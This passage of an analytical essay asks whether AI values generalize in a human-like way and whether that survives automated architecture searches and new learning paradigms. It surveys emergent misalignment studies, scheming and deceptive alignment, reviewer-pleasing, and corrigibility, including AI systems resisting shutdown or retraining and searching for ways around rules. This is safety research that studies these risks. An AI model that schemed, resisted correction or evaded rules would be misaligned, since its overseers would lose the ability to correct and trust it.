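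*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar problem with attempts to reverse misalignment. A few good examples seemed to realign the models immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) still found that good examples of almost any kind brought misalignment close to zero, whatever kind of task had caused it. If so, models generalize broadly from good examples as well as bad ones, so this tendency is not a bias towards bad conduct.

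### The learner or the text?

One explanation is that gradient descent on a transformer has a general bias towards broad changes and might spread almost any new behavior. The other is that the model has already learned from human text that certain kinds of wrongdoing go together, and fine-tuning only activates this concept. In the first case, a new architecture or optimizer could change how behavior spreads. In the second, a successor trained on the same text might generalize in much the same way even with a different design.

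Several findings favour the training text as the explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found features (recurring patterns of internal activity that researchers can label) for misaligned personas in their models. Strengthening or weakening a "toxic persona" feature changed how misaligned the model was. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applied a similar analysis to four open models from three families and found that fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and safety. The paper argues that any such features that exist before fine-tuning must come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

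*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes work by Anthropic researchers in which models that learned to cheat on their tasks for reward also became misaligned in other ways. This wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers trained on documents, written in the style of pretraining text, that broke the conceptual link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour. The intervention gives stronger evidence than a correlation would that the learner's bias alone did not cause the spread. If it had, changing what cheating means should have made little difference.

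But the persona account doesn't easily explain how the harmful behavior spreads. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a related comparison, models that had only been told to act evil showed no consistent pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08. A complete change of persona should make a model harmful everywhere, so this evidence counts against one, though it would fit a persona that becomes active only in familiar settings. The distances also reflect what the model had already learned from human text, since they were measured before fine-tuning.

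Askin and colleagues found a related limit. Their models learned bad behaviour in one of 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). The behaviour spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. A person who had turned malicious would presumably show it in critiques as well as in advice.

Filtering the pretraining text has not prevented the effect either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI, including one mixture with such text filtered out and one with extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four models became misaligned after each of three kinds of narrow fine-tuning. This result weighs against the idea that stories about wicked AI systems are the main cause. It is weaker evidence against human text in general being the cause, because a model trained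 without text about AI can still learn about wickedness from stories about people.

The most direct evidence for a bias in the learner itself comes from a network that never read human text. Askin and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on an artificial language in which each task had two acceptable answers, one of type A and one of type B. In one task, for example, the network could give either the last or the first item of a sequence. They trained it to give type A answers everywhere, then type B answers for one task in one domain. Type B answers also became more common for the same task in other domains and, to a lesser extent, for other tasks. On the easiest task, the spread to other domains stayed between 15% and 18% as the share of type B answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, it roughly doubled, from 7% to 15%.

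Human concepts of good and evil are therefore not necessary for a narrow change to spread. But neither answer was bad in itself, and the network's pretraining had included both kinds, so the artificial text may also have made the spread easier. A change in how the network does one task is very different from a model learning to write insecure code and then recommending violence.

A cleaner experiment would vary the text and the learner separately. Researchers could write two large collections of stories with the same vocabulary and the same number of lies, thefts and cruelties. Characters who lie about medicine would usually steal as well in the first collection, while each vice would occur independently of the others in the second. The researchers would pretrain several learners on each collection, such as a transformer with Adam, a transformer with Muon and a recurrent network. They would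 then fine-tune each model to lie about medicine and test whether it also recommends theft.

| Comparison | If the text causes the spread | If the learner causes the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Same learner, unlinked instead of linked stories | Spread mostly disappears | Spread remains |
| Different learner, same linked stories | Spread remains | Spread changes |

To avoid the problem with the hybrid model, researchers would have to make all the weights trainable. They would also have to compare models at equal training loss and repeat each run from several random seeds. Both the text and the design would probably have an effect, as they did for grammar, but the size of each effect would show how much of the anchor depends on the design. The Anthropic intervention resembles the first comparison, and its result suggests that the text matters more. Nobody appears to have made the second comparison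 cleanly.

### Shared simplicity and human values

The same distinction came up in an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), an edited talk by Evan Hubinger, discusses how inductive biases affect which model training produces when several would behave alike in training. In one example, a network learns to separate two classes of coloured shapes. When the colours are swapped, the network classifies by colour rather than shape, although either rule would have worked in training. Hubinger attributed this to the colour rule being simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement.

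Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout (and is not the Turner who worked with Soligo), replied that such results have more to do with data than with ease of implementation. His example was the preference for texture, which he attributed to small random crops. He wrote that networks trained with more natural crops learn shape, as people do. He added that a vision system modelled on the primate brain also relied on texture, which is evidence against the cause being peculiar to artificial networks.

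Hubinger answered that it makes little sense to ask whether data or inductive biases matter more, because both are essential and changing either one can produce almost any algorithm. He did not claim that the relevant biases are unique to artificial networks, and he reasoned that people and networks must share a good deal of simplicity bias because both generalize well. But he objected that "pure simplicity bias doesn't actually get you alignment". Even if people and AI systems shared 99% of their biases, those might be only the biases any capable learner needs.

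The vision experiments support Turner's claim about the effect of cropping, although his evidence was about texture in photographs and Hubinger's example was about colour. Hubinger is right that a learner needs both data and biases, but it is still reasonable to ask which changes the outcome more when each varies within a realistic range. The experiment with linked and unlinked stories would answer that question for values.

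Emergent misalignment supports Hubinger on simplicity. The broadly misaligned solution was more efficient because the training data was bad. After good training, the same bias may help spread good conduct, so simplicity affects how broadly a model generalizes what it learns, but not whether what it learns is good. It also doesn't favor either of two equally simple broad rules, such as "tell the truth" and "say what the reviewer approves". Hubinger applied similar reasoning to scheming, arguing that a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims could be simpler than one that really does. Robert Kirk replied in the comments that the two might be about equally complex.

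If Hubinger is right that people and networks share little beyond a bias toward simplicity, human-like values have to come from the lessons and the human text. But his claim about what they share hasn't been tested for values. People and transformers might also share more specific habits, such as inferring a whole character from one act, and the experiments so far can't distinguish habits built into the network from those it learned from text.

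### How human-like do safe motives need to be?

All this matters less if an AI system can be safe without human-like values. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argued in a December 2025 talk that people often set the standard too high. An older argument holds that values are fragile, so an AI that optimizes the whole future for even slightly wrong values will produce a result that is worthless to people. Carlsmith thinks this may be true of an all-powerful ruler, but he would not trust a human in that role either. Developers mostly try to build assistants that follow instructions safely, and he knows of no comparable argument that an AI must be exactly right to do that.

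The important property on this view is corrigibility, which in one common sense means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith imagines an AI that rejects certain acts outright, such as copying itself to another computer without permission, much as an honest person refuses to lie. Two people with slightly different ideas of what counts as a lie can both be safe to work with. The AI could also refuse an immoral order, as long as it didn't resist retraining afterwards. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which make bizarre mistakes on adversarial examples but handle most new photographs reasonably well.

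He also doubts that human-like motives would always be safer. He interprets emergent misalignment partly as a sign that human concepts shape an assistant's psychology, but an AI's situation is strange for a human-like mind. People don't let others shut them down, and many safety measures would be unethical if applied to a person. A model that generalized its values exactly as people do might therefore object to the controls its developers rely on.

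Emergent misalignment weakens part of his argument. Strange behaviour on a few inputs is tolerable if it stays confined to them, but emergent misalignment shows that it may spread, because narrow training can loosen a model's restraint in many areas at once. A model could become willing to resist shutdown through training that had nothing to do with shutdown, though none of the experiments above tested for this.

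An audience member also objected that a classifier only reacts to the images it receives, whereas a capable AI will search through many possible plans and may find exactly those on which its values and ours differ. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason for fear. He hopes that a rule filtering out forbidden acts will hold up better under search than a goal the AI tries to maximize, but he admitted that an AI pursuing a long-term result may look for a way around the rule.

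Another questioner argued that corrigible values are open to change, including changes that make them less corrigible, while an AI that has stopped being corrigible will resist changing back. All systems would then eventually become incorrigible. Carlsmith answered that people can counteract this trend, partly by using each corrigible generation to help make the next one corrigible.

The hardest objection to the anchor argument came from a questioner who described a scenario like the one in *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. In the scenario, an AI system that does most of a company's research invents a brain-inspired architecture that learns from far less data. Because of competition, the company has two months to put a million copies of the new system in charge. Carlsmith said he normally imagines AI systems built roughly as they are now. He accepted that a new paradigm is a good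 reason to worry that the old safety methods will stop working, and said researchers would need to do the relevant science before such a change.

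## What automated research changes and what it selects for

The automated searches published so far are much more modest than the one in that scenario, where an AI system invents a brain-inspired replacement for today's networks. Most change one part of the learner and keep the rest. But a fitness function, the score used to rank candidate designs, still replaces a researcher's judgement of which design is better. That choice matters because every model that uses the winning design also gets that design's inductive bias.

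### ASI-ARCH

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a group of language-model agents that design and test new network layers. Its prompts and scoring rule are public, which makes it a good case to examine. The search began with DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every position in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a running memory of fixed size, so the computation only doubles. Before DeltaNet writes to this memory, it checks what is already there and stores only the correction.

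Each experiment has four steps:

1. **Propose.** An agent receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and relevant notes from a collection of about 150 on the research literature. It writes the reasoning and the code for a new layer together. Further checks reject repeats of old ideas and code that would let the network see the words it has to predict.
2. **Train.** A network with about 20 million weights learns from a billion tokens (pieces of text) and takes a set of standard tests. If the code crashes, a debugging agent repairs it.
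3. **Analyse.** Another agent compares the result with those of closely related designs and infers which change helped.
4. **Store.** The code, scores and analysis go into a database that supplies the next proposals.

The fitness function has three equal parts:

fitness = ⅓ · [σ(loss gain) + σ(benchmark gain) + judge's mark]

Both gains are improvements over DeltaNet. The S-shaped function σ turns any gain into a number between 0 and 1, so a huge gain counts for little more than a good one. The judge is a language model that scores each design from 1 to 10 for complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty, and the formula converts this score to a number from 0 to 1.

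The judge has a lot of influence on the fitness. If σ is the usual version, which gives 0.5 for no change, then a fall in the loss, however large, adds at most 0.5/3, or 0.17, to the fitness. Raising the judge's mark from 5 to 10 adds 0.19. DeltaNet has a mark of 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, has a mark of 10, yet Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points lower on average in the largest tests. The judge's share also grew during the search, because the best designs had reached the flat part of σ after about 900 experiments. Xu and colleagues intended this, to stop the search from optimizing a single number.

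ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet at the smallest size. The researchers retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights, and 105 still beat DeltaNet, though some of these were near-duplicates with the same name. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The best raised average accuracy over 14 tests by 0.97 points, from 51.04% to 52.01%, while Mamba2, a strong human design, raised it by 0.34 points.

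The five designs beat DeltaNet by small margins, averaging 0.77 points on the tests used to guide the search and 0.29 on six new ones. One was only 0.07 points better overall. All five trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed more memory.

### Where the ideas came from

A language model sorted the ideas behind every design by origin. It traced 51.7% to the human literature and 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed 10.1% as original. Among the 105 successful designs, the share traced to earlier experiments rose to 44.8% and the share classed as original fell to 6.6%.

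The successful designs mostly reuse two familiar parts, gating and convolution. Gating multiplies a signal by a learned number so that the network can let it through or block it. Convolution is common in image networks. The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, has separate gates for nearby and distant information, so both can stay open at once. Physics-inspired mechanisms were rare among the successful designs, even though the agent was instructed to look to topology, neuroscience or quantum theory when a proposal repeated an old idea.

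This conservatism gives the anchor argument a little support, since a search that recombines familiar parts stays closer to biases that people have already studied. But those biases can still change. Singh and colleagues changed how soon a transformer generalizes just by moving one normalization step, and ASI-ARCH makes a larger change by rewriting the attention layer. Its tests measure loss, accuracy and speed, but not which functions are simple for the new layers.

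The search space was also narrow. The agents could not change the layer's inputs and outputs, the width of the network or the number of attention heads, and compute had to grow more slowly than the square of the text's length. Every candidate learned to predict the next token of the same kind of web text, using backpropagation (the standard way to compute a gradient) and the AdamW optimizer. The system also discarded any design whose training loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the design had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. This check is sensible, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

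Some of these limits look temporary. Xu and colleagues had the system turn its findings into general design rules and apply them to three other families of network, which all improved by between 0.14 and 2.05 points. When GPT-5.5 rather than people compiled the literature notes, a shorter search reached a slightly higher best score (2.55 against 2.52 on the unscaled sum of the three parts). Human ideas may therefore reach the system through a collection that no person has chosen.

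### Searches with more freedom

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang et al., 2020) let almost the whole learning algorithm vary. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from each example. The programs could use 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives, so gradient descent was not built in. The search started from empty programs, copied the better ones with random changes and removed the oldest. Good programs are rare in this space, perhaps one in 10¹² even for a trivial task.

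In an easier version, with a restricted set of operations, the search had to match the outputs of small neural networks, and it evolved programs only as general as the score required. When it had one network to match, it wrote that network's weights directly into the program. It evolved a program that learned the weights by backpropagation when it had to match 100 different networks.

With the wider set of operations, the best program reached 84.06% accuracy at distinguishing pairs of image classes, compared with 82.22% for an ordinary two-layer network. It had rediscovered several known techniques, including rescaling gradients to a fixed size. This is some evidence that a freer search would still select gradient descent because it works well, but the evidence is weak. The problems were tiny, and the search space couldn't express convolution or much depth.

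The same paper shows a search adapting an algorithm's inductive bias to its circumstances. Real and colleagues started their searches from a working neural network. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added random noise inside the network, which discourages it from relying on exact details. None of the 30 searches with 800 examples did so. When training had to be fast, all 30 searches evolved a learning rate that falls over time, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time. The researchers did not ask for either change. An automated system searching with limited computing power could likewise settle on biases that suit short training.

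Google's Lion optimizer came from a search over one component. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how a program search, which started from a hand-written optimizer, looked for better rules for changing the weights. Leaving out a term that shrinks the weights, the result is

new weight = old weight − η · sign(average of recent gradients)

The sign is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount. In the two-weight model of truth and approval, where the approval signal arrives at double strength, both weights would grow together to 0.33, as they did with Adam. Lion needs less memory than Adam, and Google used it in a model that predicts clicks on search ads. A machine-made optimizer was therefore already in commercial use by 2023, though its bias is probably closer to Adam's than to plain gradient descent's.

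*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) independently found sign-based updates, though it kept some of Adam's terms. The resemblance suggests that different searches may converge. The search also chose settings that give more weight to recent gradients than Adam's defaults do, and the paper suggests this may be because they suit the 500-step training runs used for scoring. Longer runs might have favoured different settings.

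*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, which goes further by learning the rule by which another system learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and a loss function written by people normally turns those rewards into weight changes. In DiscoRL, the loss is computed by a second neural network, the meta-network, which starts out random. Many agents play games and learn by its rule, and the system works out how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their performance. After training on 57 Atari games, the rule also worked in two collections of unfamiliar environments. A version trained on more environments did well in still others, including the dungeon game NetHack.

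The agents also learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some turned out to concern large upcoming rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be. Oh and colleagues could find this out only by studying the finished system, because the rule is a network rather than an equation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports that symbolic forms scale poorly to algorithms with many inputs, so writing such rules as readable formulas may not be practical.

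*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) extended the ASI-ARCH approach to training data and reinforcement learning. (The paper reprints ASI-ARCH's results but gives 100 billion training tokens for the largest models. ASI-ARCH's original figure of 15 billion matches the number of steps and the batch size.) In the data search, agents wrote instructions for cleaning 672 billion tokens of mostly academic text, which left 504 billion. Models trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13% over 18 tests, compared with 40.17% for those trained on the uncleaned text.

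The reinforcement learning search is closer to how developers train values. It started from GRPO, which has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. Over 300 rounds, agents rewrote how rewards change the model's weights. Ten of the new algorithms beat GRPO in small tests. On a 14-billion-weight model, the best raised accuracy on one mathematics contest from 67.5% to 80%. One new method compares each answer with every other answer in the group and randomly ignores the gradient from the most influential words. Training a model on feedback about honesty might have a different result with this method than with GRPO, but the tests covered mathematics, coding, finance and other skills.

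*Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoExplore, a system that starts with a research direction but no architecture. The first network in its most successful line classified 18.91% of small images correctly, and its best descendant classified 94.11%. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take a published paper, get its code running and look for an improvement. They beat the reported method for 105 papers, taking about five hours per paper.

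| Search | What could vary | What stayed fixed | What the score measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | Attention layer | Backpropagation, AdamW, next-token prediction, text | Loss, benchmarks, a language model's opinion |
| AutoML-Zero | Nearly the whole learning algorithm | A set of simple operations, one example at a time | Performance on held-out examples |
| Lion | Rule for changing weights | Backpropagation, architectures, data | Performance on small training tasks |
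| DiscoRL | Loss function, meaning of some predictions | Learning by gradients, the games' rewards | Agents' success in the games |
| ASI-Evolve, data | Instructions for cleaning text | The model's design and objective | A language model's rating of the cleaned text |
| ASI-Evolve, reinforcement learning | How rewards change the weights | The starting model, learning by gradients | Mathematics, a language model's opinion |
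| HypoExplore | Image network | Labelled images | Accuracy and training time |
| AutoSOTA | Code of a published method | The paper's test procedure | The paper's own main measure |

Gradient-based learning remains in nearly every row, mostly because the researchers never let the search replace it. These searches therefore can't show whether a capable AI system would keep it if it were free to change anything.

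### What the laboratories report

Most of what outsiders know about automated research comes from what the leading laboratories publish about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate.

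OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. The company's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. Help Net Security (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

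An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, was less favourable. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they fit the laboratories' own accounts, in which people direct the research and AI systems carry it out.

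This division of labour leaves large decisions, such as whether to replace the transformer, with people, but they may already be losing control of smaller ones. An agent that writes most of the code will often choose the batch size, the position of a normalization step or a small constant that prevents division by zero. All three can change which solution a network learns, and a reviewer who sees the loss go down has little reason to ask about them.

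### What the scores select for

When a score ignores some property of a design, the property doesn't necessarily disappear. Its fate depends on whether it tends to accompany good scores. Suppose that every candidate has a performance p and a human-likeness h, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and that the two follow bell curves with correlation ρ. If a search picks the best performer out of n candidates, the human-likeness to expect from the winner is

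expected h = ρ · (expected best p out of n)

With 1,773 independent candidates, the best performer would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average. ASI-ARCH's designs descend from one another, so this figure is only an illustration. If ρ is 0.3, the winner should be about one standard deviation more human-like than a typical candidate, and if ρ is −0.3, about one standard deviation less. If ρ is zero, selection has no effect on human-likeness on average. The sign of ρ matters more as a search tries more candidates.

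None of the eight scores in the table has to reward human-like generalization. ASI-ARCH's score comes closest. Its loss measures how well a network predicts text that people wrote, and its benchmarks include HellaSwag, which tests how everyday scenes continue, and Social IQA, which tests why people act as they do. A network with no grasp of human expectations would do badly. But the benchmark questions have settled answers, so two designs could score the same on them even if the same training would teach one to tell the truth and the other to say what the reviewer approves of. The third part of the score rewards novelty, so if anything it slightly favours moving away from familiar designs.

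The data search in ASI-Evolve shows how an average can hide changes of this kind. Cleaning the text raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 18.64 points, but lowered the scores on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag by 3.1 points and Social IQA by 0.8. The score on CSQA, another common-sense test, rose by 18.8 points, so the cleaning did not damage everyday understanding in general. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen a four-point gain and missed the losses.

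People labelled the images used in the AutoML-Zero and HypoExplore searches, but both searches would give a perfect score to a network that recognized cats by their fur, as long as it classified the test images correctly. HypoExplore has a language model look at misclassified images, which could in principle catch unnatural mistakes, but its comments affect only later ideas, not the score. DiscoRL's agents learn from rewards without human examples, which brings other problems. A winning strategy that no person would think of counts as much as any other. Lion's search measured how well training went. AutoSOTA would favour human-likeness only if the paper it was improving measured it.

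The same pressure exists without automation, since engineers adopted Muon for its speed and also got its different bias. Automation increases the number of candidate designs and removes the researcher who might notice that a design with good scores behaves oddly.

### Accuracy and likeness to human vision

Computer vision offers a test of the sign of ρ, because engineers have spent more than a decade selecting image networks for accuracy. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Serre and colleagues, 2023) compares such networks with the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that primates use to recognize objects. In earlier work, networks that classified photographs more accurately had also been better at predicting how neurons in this region respond to images. Linsley and colleagues found in three experiments that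 more accurate networks now predicted these responses less well. Maps of the brain activity that parts of an image evoke suggested that this was because the networks relied on different visual features from those the neurons encode, a mismatch that grew with accuracy.

On this evidence, ρ was positive at first and later negative. A plausible reason is that weak networks improve by learning the obvious features, which people also use, while strong networks have to find other patterns that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues' altered images show that many such patterns exist. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though, because accuracy and the match with the brain improved together when Linsley and colleagues added a training procedure that pulls a network towards the features people use.

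Similarity to humans and other primates does not fall with scale on every measure. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, they kept getting better at matching primates' behaviour in recognizing objects, but their match with neural activity levelled off. The strong preference for shape in the vision transformer with 22 billion weights also counts against a general decline. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) reports that, among language models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, bigger ones better predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories.

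For values, behaviour is a more relevant measure than resemblance to brain activity, because what matters is what a successor does. The scaling results are therefore somewhat reassuring, but they mostly concern size, and an architecture search compares designs of about the same size. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. Scale and architecture had hardly any effect on how well the networks agreed with people, while the training data and the objective had a large one. If values behave like these judgements, ρ may be close to zero for architectures, and the searches over data and learning rules deserve more concern.

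### Activation functions fitted to a task

The second test concerns simplicity, which here means roughly that a function's output changes smoothly as its input changes. If gradient descent on transformers generalizes well because it favours simple functions, we might expect a search for performance to keep that preference. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an automated procedure to learn the activation function separately for each kind of task.

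For image classification, the learned activation functions were nearly identical to the ReLU and the GELU, a smoother relative that many transformers use. People had already found about the best choice, and the search kept its bias toward simple functions. For tabular data, predicting numerical quantities and the kind of arithmetic used in grokking experiments, the search found activation functions that made a network more inclined to learn complex functions, and the network performed better.

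The search also moved away from simplicity on tasks where a spurious feature offered an easy shortcut and the researchers wanted the model to learn a more complex function. Abandoning today's bias can therefore bring a model closer to what people intend. It did so here because the tests included examples on which the shortcut failed, so the shortcut scored worse than the intended function. A model that has to choose between "agree with the user" and a more complicated rule about evidence might be in the same position, and a weaker preference for simplicity could then help it learn honesty.

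Searches of this kind are spreading. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026), which Xu and colleagues cite, also used an evolutionary search to find functions that generalize better. The effect of such a search on values will depend partly on the tasks used for scoring. Mathematics and code are convenient because a computer can check the answers. But activation functions tuned on mathematics can work poorly on ordinary language, as they did in the small transformers, and most lessons about honesty and harm are written in ordinary language.

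## Would human-like generalization survive a new architecture or learning paradigm?

Tuning an activation function leaves most of a learner unchanged, but other changes would alter more. A model with a new component, such as a state-space layer in place of attention, can still learn from the same text by the same training procedure. A new optimizer changes which solutions training reaches. A new training objective changes what counts as an error, for example when a model has to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The largest change is a new learning paradigm, which changes both the kind of signal the system learns from and the learning process, for example by training it on rewards for its own actions instead of on human text.

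In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander arranges AI systems in a family tree. Its landmarks include the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before answering (2024). He suggests that a paradigm change is larger the further back the new system and today's language models last shared an ancestor. Yann LeCun, a critic of language models, thinks the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which could do roughly whatever people can) may use deep learning without being language models. That would put the split between 2010 and 2017.

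The tree measures how new a design is, which is a poor guide to how the design affects values. For example, training on human feedback came late and left the transformer architecture in place, but it turned text predictors into assistants.

The name "continual learning" can also mislead, because a system that keeps learning after its release could be a minor addition or a new paradigm. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes today's cycle, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts useful progress from models that write notes and read them later, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) also say the field mostly treats continual learning as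 a problem of managing the model's context. A system that rewrote its own weights every day in response to its successes and failures would be a much bigger change, because after a year most of its lessons might not have come from humans. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called continual learning less difficult than it seems.

### What any successful learner needs

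One reason to expect some of today's biases to survive is that no learner could work without them. Real data often compresses a great deal, so a learner that does well on it has to favour rules with short descriptions, whatever its design. This is consistent with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no bias is better than any other when performance on unseen cases is averaged over every possible way of labelling the data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems are nothing like that average. Almost all possible labellings are patternless, and fewer than one in a thousand lists of zeros and ones can be described by a program more than ten bits shorter than the list itself.

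Goldblum and colleagues also give evidence that this bias extends beyond one domain. Networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and language models were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences, even with random weights.

A search for better designs would probably keep a simplicity bias, since a learner without one would fail the search's tests. But the argument guarantees only a coarse bias, with simplicity measured by program length. Suppose again that the truth rule takes 40 bits to describe, the approval rule 50, and a table of memorized answers a million. Any successful learner has to avoid the table, but it could still prefer either rule, because a preference for a rule 10 bits shorter hardly affects performance on ordinary problems.

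A commenter on the essay *Foom & Doom 1* notes that RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which all carry a running memory, match the transformer but don't substantially exceed it. The commenter infers that these architectures share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. That may be right about performance, but the stock-price networks also had similar average errors and still made different predictions.

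### Do different networks form the same concepts?

A more ambitious argument holds that capable networks converge on similar internal representations because they all model the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) call this *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. To test it, they took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether the two kinds of model put the same items close together. For each item x, let N_A(x) be its k nearest neighbours inside model A and N_B(x) its k nearest neighbours inside model B. The alignment of the models is

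alignment = average over x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that the models agree on three of an item's ten neighbours on average. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, although they were not trained on images. The highest score was about 0.16, well above the 0.01 or so that unrelated models would score on the 1,024 pairs in the test. But at 0.16, more than eight in ten neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

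"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why different models might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and a bias towards simplicity pushes different models towards the same one. If these reasons hold, a model with a new architecture would still learn many of its concepts from the world itself.

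Two papers from 2026 weaken the evidence for convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when nothing meaningful connects them. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the test from about a thousand items to millions. Agreement about neighbours fell substantially, and what remained was mostly about broad categories. A larger collection is a harder test because a lighthouse's nearest neighbour might be any seaside building in a small collection, but with thousands of lighthouses to choose from, the models have to agree on finer details.

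The comparison of pictures with captions also provides little evidence about architecture, because the models on both sides were transformers. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) varied the architecture directly in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*. They measured how well 224 networks predicted activity in the visual cortex of people looking at photographs. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted it about equally well when other factors were similar, and so did networks with quite different objectives. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

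That is encouraging for a successor with a new architecture but the same data. It is also further evidence that data can outweigh design, as in the experiments on shape and texture. However, Conwell and colleagues found that many networks predicted the brain equally well even though their representations clearly differed from one another, so equal scores can't show that two networks have the same concepts.

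John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a theoretical reason to expect shared concepts. It holds that many different minds will summarize the world in similar ways because some summaries carry most of what is useful to know. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make part of this precise in *Natural Latents*. Take a coin with an unknown bias and split 2,000 flips into two halves. The bias has two properties:

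- Once someone knows the bias, the first half says nothing more about the second.
- Either half alone is enough to estimate the bias closely.

Suppose two learners predict the flips equally well, and one of them tracks the bias. The other may store its information in a strange form, but the bias must be approximately computable from whatever quantity that learner uses to account for the connection between the halves.

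This works well for coins and temperatures, but it is less clear for honesty, which is not a hidden quantity that any small sample of conduct would reveal. The theorem also doesn't favour good concepts over bad ones. A reviewer's tastes influence every verdict, so a learner that sees enough verdicts may find "what the reviewer approves" at least as natural a concept as "what is true".

### From shared concepts to shared values

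Two systems with exactly the same concepts could still have different values. A con artist, for example, needs an accurate understanding of honesty, and of what other people take for honesty, to deceive them. The networks trained with SGD and those trained with Muon all learned both the digit and the pixel, but the optimizer affected which one determined the answer. If changing the optimizer can have this effect within a single architecture, shared concepts are not enough to preserve values across a larger change.

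Developers who want a successor to be honest have an easier job if it already has a concept of honesty for their training to strengthen. A few examples may then be enough, whereas a system without the concept would have to learn it from the examples. But training still has to connect the concept to the system's behavior. In today's language models, human text supplies much of that connection.

### Byrnes's case for a break

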